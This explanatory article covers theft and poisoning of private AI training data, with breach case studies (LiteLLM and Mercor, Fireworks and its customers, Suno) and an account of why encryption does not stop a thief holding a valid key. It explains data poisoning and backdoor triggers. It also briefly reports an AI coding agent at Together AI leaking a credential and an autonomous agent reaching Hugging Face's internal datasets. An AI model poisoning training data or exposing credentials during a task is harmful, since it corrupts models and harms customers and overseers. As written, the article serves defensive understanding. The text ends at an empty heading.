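# The theft of private training data from the cloud and the difficulty of trusting customer data

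## What is private training data, and why are theft and poisoning separate problems?

Private training data is data that a company uses to train an AI model and does not publish. It includes chat logs, customer records and answers that companies pay experts to write. Much of it is customer data, which a company gathers from the people who use its products, including what they type, upload and click on, and how they rate the answers. Companies usually keep private training data in cloud storage, often on machines rented from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

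Outsiders have stolen private training data. People can also poison it, which means planting records in it to make the model behave the way they want. These are separate problems because theft requires only the ability to read the data, while poisoning requires the ability to write to it. Keeping intruders out of the storage isn't enough to prevent poisoning, because a chatbot's customers can often add to the data simply by using the product. Following a single message from the product to a finished model helps show who can read the data and who can write to it.

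### One message on its way into a model

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The chatbot says a few days. The customer replies that it keeps for three weeks and clicks thumbs down.

The product writes this exchange into a log. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a primer for developers, explains that the logs of an AI system can hold the queries people make, the version of the model that answered and the data that went into it. Consumer chatbots can record much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, shared screens, feedback, information from connected apps and even the model's "thinking steps". At this point the customer, the company's programs and any employee with access to the logs can read the message. The company's software wrote everything around the customer's own words, such as the time and the rating.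 Isaac and Reno advise developers to give each person only the access the job requires and to keep sensitive data out of logs, though the latter is hard when the log consists of conversations.

A program copies the exchange from the log into a bucket, a named container for files in a cloud storage service, with its own access rules. A request to read or write a private file carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof that the request is authorised. The service checks the credential against the bucket's rules and carries out or refuses the request. If someone else obtains an engineer's key, the service will generally treat that person as the engineer. So the readers at this step are all the people and programs with credentials that permit reading, and the writers are all those with credentials that permit writing. The two groups can differ, because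 a company can let its logging program add files to a bucket without letting it read them back.

The cloud provider and the company that rents the storage split the security work. The provider guards the buildings, machines and storage software. The company decides who gets credentials, what each credential permits and what goes into the bucket. If an engineer pastes a key into a public web page, the data can be stolen even if the provider's security works perfectly. The provider also has no duty to check whether the files are true, so it will store false ones too.

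Customers do not always know what ends up in a bucket. In July 2026 a researcher known as Cerblab examined Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Cerblab told the tool to reply "OK" and open no files, but it still sent the whole code repository (the project's files and their change history) to a Google Cloud bucket, according to findings quoted in Gergely's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The data sent could include passwords and keys, and according to Cerblab, turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads.

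SpaceXAI gave a different account in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company said it had respected the choice of users who disabled data upload, and that retention had been on by default in the early beta for customers without a zero-retention agreement. The two accounts may concern different settings. Cerblab added that none of this proves the company trained on the code. SpaceXAI promised to delete everything, but Axios pointed out that developers whose repositories contained credentials may still have to replace them, since deletion does not undo an earlier exposure.

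A raw chat does not show a model what a good answer would have been, so companies pay people to read and label a sample of chats. Google says its reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, judge whether answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Reviewers therefore both read customers' chats and write material used to improve the model. A reviewer who knows about food safety may throw out the customer's correction about the rice, but one in a hurry may leave it in.

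Google disconnects chats from the customer's account before it sends them to service providers. This helps, but it doesn't reliably remove what people type about themselves. Fortune (2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers for Meta, who had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses in chats with the company's AI. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts at least 30 intermediary companies that do data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each firm that handles chats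 has its own staff, computers and credentials, so a message sent to these firms may have many more possible readers than it had in the log.

Next comes the training run. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training is a program that reads records and adjusts the weights a little at a time. Large language models usually go through several stages of this:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. Written out, the program looks for weights that make the sum of log p(next word | preceding words), over the whole training set, as large as possible. No term in that sum measures whether a sentence is true.
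- In fine-tuning, the company continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers.
- In preference training, the company uses people's judgements of answers, including thumbs up and thumbs down. A common method first trains a second model to predict the ratings and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that second model.

The exchange about rice could enter at any of these stages: as plain text, as a question with a reviewer's improved answer, or as a rating. Customers cannot easily find out which. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says only that it may use people's content to train its models. The training program reads the records with its own credential. The engineers who run it can usually read them too, and some can change them. This access makes the machines an attractive target. In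 *Becoming the trainer*, IBM warns that the notebooks where engineers write and run code can also contain credentials for other services.

Training produces a file of weights. Nobody can open it and look up the sentence about rice, and Anthropic stresses in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models do not store text like a database. But Isaac and Reno describe attacks in which someone questions a model to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set, or to reconstruct parts of the data. If the customer later deletes the chat, Anthropic will not use it to train future models, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, any effect the sentence had on models already trained will remain.

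### What the large providers collect and keep

Whether a message can be used for training depends on the provider's terms. In autumn 2026, messages from ordinary consumer accounts usually can be, unless the customer objects. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* give the details for ChatGPT. GitHub announced its current policy for the coding assistant Copilot in spring 2026.

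| Product | Does the company train on it? | How to stop it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (OpenAI) | Yes, by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; longer if OpenAI has already de-identified it or has security or legal reasons |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off |
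| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | Yes, if the customer's setting allows it | Turn off the model improvement setting, or use an incognito chat | Up to five years in de-identified form if the customer allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ (GitHub) | Yes, by default since 24 April 2026 | Opt out in settings under "Privacy" | The announcement gives no period |

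Anthropic (2025) required existing Claude users to pick a training setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using the product, and describes this as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interprets the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Anthropic's later policy updates, up to the July 2026 summary in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, kept this setting.

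Some AI companies exclude business customers' data from training by default. OpenAI does this for its business plans and its programming interface, and GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business and Enterprise. Cursor, another coding tool, promises not to train on code while its Privacy Mode is on, which is the default for enterprise teams.

Coding tools collect more than the questions people ask. The data GitHub lists includes suggestions the programmer accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure, how the programmer moves around in it, and ratings. GitHub says it does not use private repositories "at rest", but code that Copilot processes while somebody works in a private repository can be used for training unless that person opts out. GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft. It says it will not share the data with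 independent service providers, but ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* points to a line in the company's FAQ that lets it use service providers to help with training on its behalf.

The opt-outs also have exceptions, and the most relevant here is for ratings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploads. Anthropic stores the whole conversation related to the feedback for up to five years. A customer who rates a response can therefore influence a model, but may also hand over text that would otherwise have stayed out of training.

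The opt-outs protect privacy but don't filter out bad data, since somebody who wants to corrupt a model won't opt out. Anthropic also separates chats from the user's ID before using them. This de-identification helps protect the customer if the data leaks, but it may make it harder for a company that later finds a malicious record to trace who sent it and what else they sent.

### Secret, unaltered and false

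Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorised parties can read the data, from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the data since a given moment. A company can check integrity by computing a short fingerprint of a file when it arrives, storing the fingerprint somewhere safe, and computing it again later. If the two fingerprints differ, the file has changed.

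Now suppose the company protects the message about rice perfectly. It encrypts the file, only one reviewer and the training program ever read it, and a year later the fingerprint still matches. Confidentiality and integrity are both intact, but the message's claim that rice keeps for three weeks is still false. The matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since it arrived, and the mistake was already in it then.

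Poisoning means adding or changing records in a training set in order to alter what the trained model does. A confused customer's honest mistake is therefore not poisoning, but it can contain exactly the same words as a deliberate lie, so a defender may not be able to tell them apart from the text alone. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes adding corrupt data from changing data that is already there. Changing a stored record violates its integrity and requires a credential with write permission or some other way into the storage, while adding a record may require only a customer account.

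*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) gives an example of poisoning without a break-in. A dishonest firm floods people with spam that contains a competitor's name. The spam filter learns from this mail to associate the name with spam, and then hides the competitor's real messages. The dishonest firm only sends email, which anyone may do, and never touches the filter's stored data.

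Some poisoning aims at a backdoor: planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker has chosen. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets the backdoor off. In a classic illustration, a program that recognises traffic signs works normally until it sees a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, which it takes for a speed limit sign. The sticker is the trigger. An owner who tests the program on ordinary signs will see nothing wrong. (Cinà and colleagues would say that such an attack violates the integrity of the model. That is a different use of the word from integrity of data, and a model can lose the one while every file it learned from keeps the other.)

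Theft and poisoning can each happen without the other. A thief who copies a bucket changes no records, so the model trained on them comes out the same. A customer can poison a model through the product without seeing anyone else's data. Isaac and Reno list unauthorised access and malicious feedback as separate threats, and a company that has dealt with one cannot assume it has made much progress on the other.

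### How practitioners first heard of the problem

Researchers had described poisoning attacks on spam filters by 2008, but guidance for working engineers came later. In November 2019, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, gave Microsoft teams a set of questions for security reviews. One was "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" The paper called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it, and told teams to assume that both their data and its supplier were compromised. For data that customers provide directly, it asked how the team secures the data and, separately, what happens if the data is malicious.

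Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and asked each to name the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, the most common choice, and six chose the theft of a model through repeated queries. (The published counts add up to 29, so there is a small error somewhere.) Theft of stored training data was not among the options, presumably because it counted as ordinary computer security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.

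The sample was small and left out start-ups, but it leaned towards fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, where one would expect people to be better prepared than average. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which builds on this study, cites 72 later interviews in which Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness of security and privacy threats among practitioners, who put functionality first.

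Some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their suppliers to handle the problem. One respondent, who rented machine learning as a service, relied on the provider for "robust algorithms and platforms". This is partly reasonable for theft, since the provider guards the machines. It is unlikely to work against poisoning by customers, because the company's own logging program saves the poisoned chats with a valid credential, which looks normal to the storage service.

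## How is private training data stolen from the cloud?

To copy a file from a bucket, a thief has to send the storage service a request that it will accept. If somebody has left the bucket open to the public, the service accepts requests from anyone. Otherwise the thief needs a credential, which can be stolen from an employee's computer, a server running software that the thief has tampered with, or a supplier to which the company gave a key. A thief who works for the company may already have one. Thefts often combine these methods.

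### Storage left open by mistake

Cloud storage services let the owner of a bucket make it public, so that anyone can read its files without a credential. This setting suits the pictures on a public website, but owners sometimes apply it to private files by mistake. WotNot, which provides chatbots to other businesses, exposed 346,000 customer files this way in 2024, including identity documents and medical records. In a statement reproduced in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, WotNot said it had changed the bucket's rules "to accommodate a specific use case" and had failed to check thoroughly who could reach the files.

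People search for open buckets with programs that try large numbers of likely addresses. When an address responds, the program can request a list of the files and download them without breaking in.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an open bucket belonging to 302.ai, a company that sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through a single service. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the bucket was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Most of this was images, video and audio, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs and 26,000 ZIP archives of conversations and attached files. The logs recorded the user's prompts, the responses, the model used, the time and the cost. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably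 typed in themselves. Others came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot, and those customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai.

Since 302.ai is an intermediary, these logs may never have trained a model, but AI companies do train on logs of this kind.

The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that anybody malicious had downloaded it, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. Anyone can read a public bucket, so a thief's requests look much like everybody else's, and an owner who didn't notice the bucket was open may not have logged requests. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* makes a similar point about another leak: once information has been open to the internet, it is hard to find out whether anyone copied it.

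### Credentials taken from one employee

Engineers' computers usually store credentials for the company's code and cloud accounts so that their tools can work without repeatedly asking for a password. A malicious program on such a computer can read the credentials and send them to an attacker, who can then use them from elsewhere unless the company restricts where they are valid.

Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, was breached in November 2025. According to Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026), the attacker used Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, to hack an employee and obtain credentials for GitHub and cloud services. The attacker took source code and the personal data of 55.3 million users, including email addresses, phone numbers and tens of thousands of purchase records with partial card details.

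A file in the code also listed Suno's training datasets by name and length, including 152,162 hours of "ytm_tagged", 113,879 hours of "youtube_music" and 62,117 hours of "pond5_music". The nine entries that Cyber Daily quotes add up to about 382,000 hours, or more than 43 years of audio. The report does not mention any theft of the recordings. But losing the list may have been more damaging than losing the recordings would have been, because record companies were already suing Suno over its training data and their trade association had accused it of copying music from YouTube.

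Suno called the incident limited and said it mainly involved outdated source code and no sensitive personal information. It therefore decided that privacy law did not require it to notify users individually. But the breach affected 55 million people, even if most of them lost only an email address. It became widely known in July 2026, about eight months later, after the news site 404 Media reported on it.

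### Malicious packages: from LiteLLM to Mercor

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install packages of ready-made code from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for the programming language Python. A package generally runs with the same access as the program or person that uses it. If it is installed on a server that holds cloud keys, its code can read those keys without anyone being tricked into giving away a password.

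LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites the security firm Snyk for the figure that developers typically download it millions of times a day. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP turned it into a tool for collecting credentials. The attack went roughly as follows:

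1. TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security holes.
2. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build system, the automated machinery that tests and publishes new versions. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), this gave the attackers the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. LiteLLM was a little more cautious in a statement that METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* passed on, and said that it believed the compromise had started with Trivy.
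3. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.
4. On machines that installed these versions, the code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.
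5. The attackers checked which of the stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming them, they were listing the databases, buckets and user roles in the victims' cloud accounts. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, takes this last step from an investigation by the security firm Wiz.

Sources differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. According to an alert from NHS Digital, which issues security warnings to England's health service, PyPI blocked the package at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. The Next Web dates the releases to 27 March, but LiteLLM and the NHS give the 24th. At The Next Web's figure of 97 million downloads a month, 40 minutes corresponds to about 90,000 downloads and three hours to about 400,000.

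Not all of those downloads would have been malicious, because many users set their systems to install one fixed version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, also used a fixed version, and LiteLLM said customers who ran it were not affected.

FutureSearch was the first to report litellm 1.82.8 to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how people tried to warn each other in a public discussion of the problem. The project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's accounts as well.

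LiteLLM then stopped publishing new versions while outside investigators compared the fingerprints of earlier releases with the public source code. Hartman reports that they found no other altered versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release on 30 March, built on a new system with stronger checks. This made the package safe to install again, but it could not protect credentials that had already been stolen.

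#### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. A supplier like this is a valuable target for data thieves because it may hold confidential material from several competing labs.

On 31 March, Mercor became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the attack had hit it. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were at work. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the thieves' claims.

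Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that researchers at Wiz believed had begun working with TeamPCP. Lapsus$ said it had about 4 terabytes of data, which Hartman breaks down as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang also posted samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

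The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they can't show how much more it had or what the rest contained. Extortionists also have a reason to exaggerate. Some coverage didn't separate what the samples showed from what the group claimed. The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found that the breach exposed about four terabytes, but then attributed the details to court filings and the hackers.

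Hartman relays a report that the thieves got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that connects a company's machines in a private network. The malicious versions of LiteLLM could have collected such a credential, but Nolan wrote on 2 April that it was still unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

It's uncertain whether the thieves got any training data. The gang's list doesn't include a training dataset, although the code and the database on it could contain parts of one. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that datasets used by Mercor's customers, and information about their secret projects, may have been exposed. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, adds that the thieves may have learned how labs select data, instruct people to label it and plan their training. It argues that this would be worse for a lab than losing a dataset, since a competitor would find the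 method harder to replicate than the data. That seems plausible for the largest labs, which can afford to commission similar data.

Mercor's customers reacted in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. On 1 April a resident of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor, alleging that its poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

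#### What turned up in August

In August 2026 several security firms published counts of the credentials that TeamPCP had collected. CloudSEK obtained a dataset of about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that the totals show whose credentials were probably stolen and are not a count of victims. Thieves may never have used most of the credentials. CloudSEK said that the files came from confidential sources, so outsiders cannot easily check how it got them.

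Hudson Rock, another security firm, found 2,488 business domains in an archive of 433,909 files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Corgea (2026) reports that a third firm, StepSecurity, counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations. That count covers 19 to 24 March, but the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared only on 24 March, so some of the secrets probably came from the attack on Trivy. Several reports also mention 434,000 compromised build pipelines, but that figure is nearly identical to the number of files and is probably a mistake for it.

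The list of organisations included Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked. The organisation concerned had insisted that it had rotated them (replaced them with new ones). It may have created new keys without cancelling the old ones.

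### Breached suppliers

A company that wants a supplier to work on its data can copy the data to the supplier's systems or give the supplier an access key to the storage bucket that holds it. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's systems can steal the copy or use the key. The company may not learn of the theft until the supplier reports it.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events from bulletins published by Fireworks and its customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks for evaluation jobs (automated tests of models). Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models,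 datasets or training data.

The second breach came through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October. The next day they used it to reach those machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the bulletin quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

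On 9 November Fireworks revised its account to say that the attackers had reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Reports disagree about which breach exposed the datasets. Bloomberg's story, republished by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), connects them with the first, while Greig lists datasets among the things taken in the second. Both breaches may have exposed datasets. Fireworks suspended customers' self-service uploads and downloads of datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin.

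The thieves may have wanted access to language models rather than training data. Fireworks blames a group that practises "LLMjacking", which means stealing such access and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. Greig quotes researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that the attribution to this group is Fireworks' own. If Fireworks is right, companies that hold training data have to worry about thieves who want their computing accounts and take the data because it is there.

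#### Cursor, Uber and Notion

The clearest theft of training data in this affair happened at Cursor, the coding tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that the company had given Fireworks a key to a bucket of coding agent traces, step-by-step records of what the tool did for a programmer. They came mostly from 2025 and from customers who were not using Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on them. An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket.

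The bucket was read-only, so the key let the attacker copy traces but not change them. But a few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff work with and copy archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of these credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it.

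Cursor says that the stolen traces came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed. But the attacker needed only a few working keys to get from a bucket of old records into other systems.

Uber's case shows how little time there can be to react. Fireworks, an Uber supplier, found the first intrusion on 6 October and began to contain it. The next day, someone used a Fireworks credential to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. David notes that the credential was valid, so Uber's alerts did not fire. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Uber has not published a total, but Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* counts at least 7,870 affected people in the notices from three states. Uber said it had found no misuse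 of the data. The published accounts do not establish whether Uber was using the licences to train anything.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had chat transcripts stolen from Fireworks. It had used Fireworks to sort chats by topic and purpose for a feature that shows customers how they use AI, so the transcripts were customer data but not necessarily training data. On 2 November, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion still disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might also be affected, and by 8 November it had confirmed this, so the deletion had come too late to prevent the theft.

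Notion says the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most of the chats had no label showing who wrote them. The chats could still contain names or passwords that people had typed. Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks said its main service for running models keeps no data by default and that it had found no impact there. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Notion's chats passed through some other part of Fireworks' systems.

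Customers can rarely check a promise like this from outside. Researchers at the security firm Dragos tried something close to such a check by planting secrets in prompts to AI services and watching strangers use them, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

Cursor, Uber and Notion all point to Fireworks, but David cautions that none of the public statements confirm that one intrusion was behind all three.

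### Insiders

Insiders don't need to steal credentials, because the company gives them credentials for their work. They can read files they are allowed to read and copy them to a place the company doesn't control, such as a personal cloud account. Reading the files looks like ordinary work in the storage service's logs. Someone who reviews chats for the company could even photograph the screen, which would leave no trace in the company's logs.

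The best-documented theft case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, though it didn't involve training data. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to US prosecutors, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection at first.

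The files Ding took described Google's specialised AI chips and the systems built around them, the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. They also covered a network card that Google had designed for its AI machines. The charges did not concern customers' chats or other training records. The same method would work for a file of chat logs, although a dataset of many terabytes would be much harder to take out through a notes app.

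### How common is exposed training data?

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many buckets with AI training data are open to the public. That would require a list of such buckets, including the closed ones, and companies don't publish where they keep their data. Existing measurements cover related things, mostly apps that use AI.

In early 2026 an independent researcher who goes by Harry found that anyone could read the stored messages of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to well-known models. The app used Firebase, Google's service for storing app data, with settings that made it easy to register as an authorised user. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Harry had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 people. Harry then built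 a tool to look for the same flaw in 200 other iPhone apps and found it in 103.

*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a much larger study that found a much lower rate. Of 159,041 apps made with Lovable, a service that builds apps from written instructions, about 4,000 (2.5%) leaked private data. The two figures are compatible because the researchers tested different kinds of apps for different problems. Neither 2.5% nor 50% is a sensible guess for the storage of a large AI company, which has a security team and far fewer buckets than there are apps.

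In 2024, the security software company Legit Security searched the internet for systems closer to the ones that AI developers use. It found hundreds of open model servers and vector databases, which store text in a form that AI programs can search by meaning. These systems leaked emails, financial records and keys, according to the OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024). There is no total to compare this count with, and most of the owners have since secured their servers.

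Security vendors publish most of these numbers, including the August counts for LiteLLM. They have the tools to collect them, but they also have products to sell, so they have little reason to publish a search that finds nothing. Their figures may still be accurate. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, for instance, reported nearly the same number of organisations, but they seem to have counted much the same files, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many of those organisations were harmed.

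Disclosed breaches are a biased sample of thefts. A company has to notice a theft before it can disclose it, and notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that loses only its labelling instructions may have no duty to tell the public. Open storage buckets are probably overrepresented because outsiders can find them without permission, and extortion is overrepresented because the thieves publicize their thefts. Thefts by careful insiders are likely to be missing. Some companies report early. Within days of the discovery, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets, before the company knew whether customers were affected. Suno's users, by contrast, did not learn of its breach until a journalist reported it.

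## Why do encryption and access controls leave the data exposed?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft encrypt the files in their cloud storage by default, so most of the stolen files were probably encrypted on the disk. This protects the data from someone who obtains the encrypted version without the key. It didn't stop the thieves, because a storage service normally decrypts a file for anyone who presents a credential that permits reading it.

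### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk. If somebody steals the disk from a data centre, or the provider throws it out without wiping it, whoever ends up with it can't read the files.

Encryption in transit protects data while it moves between computers, for example when a customer's phone sends a chat to the company's server. Somebody who taps the network can't read the chat, but the computers at both ends can. If the chat passes through several companies, each one usually decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next.

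Encryption in use would keep data hidden while a program works on it, but this is much harder because an ordinary processor needs the actual numbers to do the arithmetic of training. Cryptographers have found ways around this. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multi-party computation, several computers share a calculation so that none of them sees all the data. But both require so much extra computation and communication that they only work for small datasets and models, according to *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024).

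Companies report that they often don't encrypt their data. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 3,120 security and IT managers, who said that 47% of their sensitive cloud data was unencrypted. That figure is hard to reconcile with encryption by default, but some respondents may have counted only the encryption they manage themselves. Thales, which paid for the survey, also sells encryption products. The survey's finding on credential theft may matter more here. Among organisations that had experienced attacks on their cloud systems, 67% named credential theft, more than named any other technique.

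### One request with a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies a key from the laptop of an engineer who works on training. The key permits reading a bucket of chat logs. The storage service has encrypted each file with its own data key. It keeps the data key next to the file, but in encrypted form, and only a separate key service can decrypt it. The theft then goes like this:

1. The thief's program opens an encrypted connection to the storage service, so nobody on the network between them can see what follows.
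2. The program asks for a file and signs the request with the stolen key.
3. The storage service checks the signature, finds that it belongs to the engineer, and looks up whether the engineer may read the bucket. The engineer may.
4. The storage service asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The key service checks whether the engineer may use it. Again the answer is yes, since the engineer couldn't do the job otherwise.
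5. The storage service decrypts the file and sends it through the encrypted connection.
6. The thief's computer saves a readable copy.

The thief didn't have to break any encryption, and encryption in transit hid the stolen file on its way out. If the company encrypted files before uploading them and kept the key away from the storage service, the thief would get scrambled files. But the training machines would need the key, so an intruder on one of them could steal both the key and the files.

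Something similar happened to Together AI, which runs models for other businesses. It had collected samples of customers' prompts for software tests and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents put a credential for that repository into public code on GitHub. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, even though the repository was still private. The samples came from requests to three models, mostly made on four days in June and July 2026.

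### Why training needs wide access

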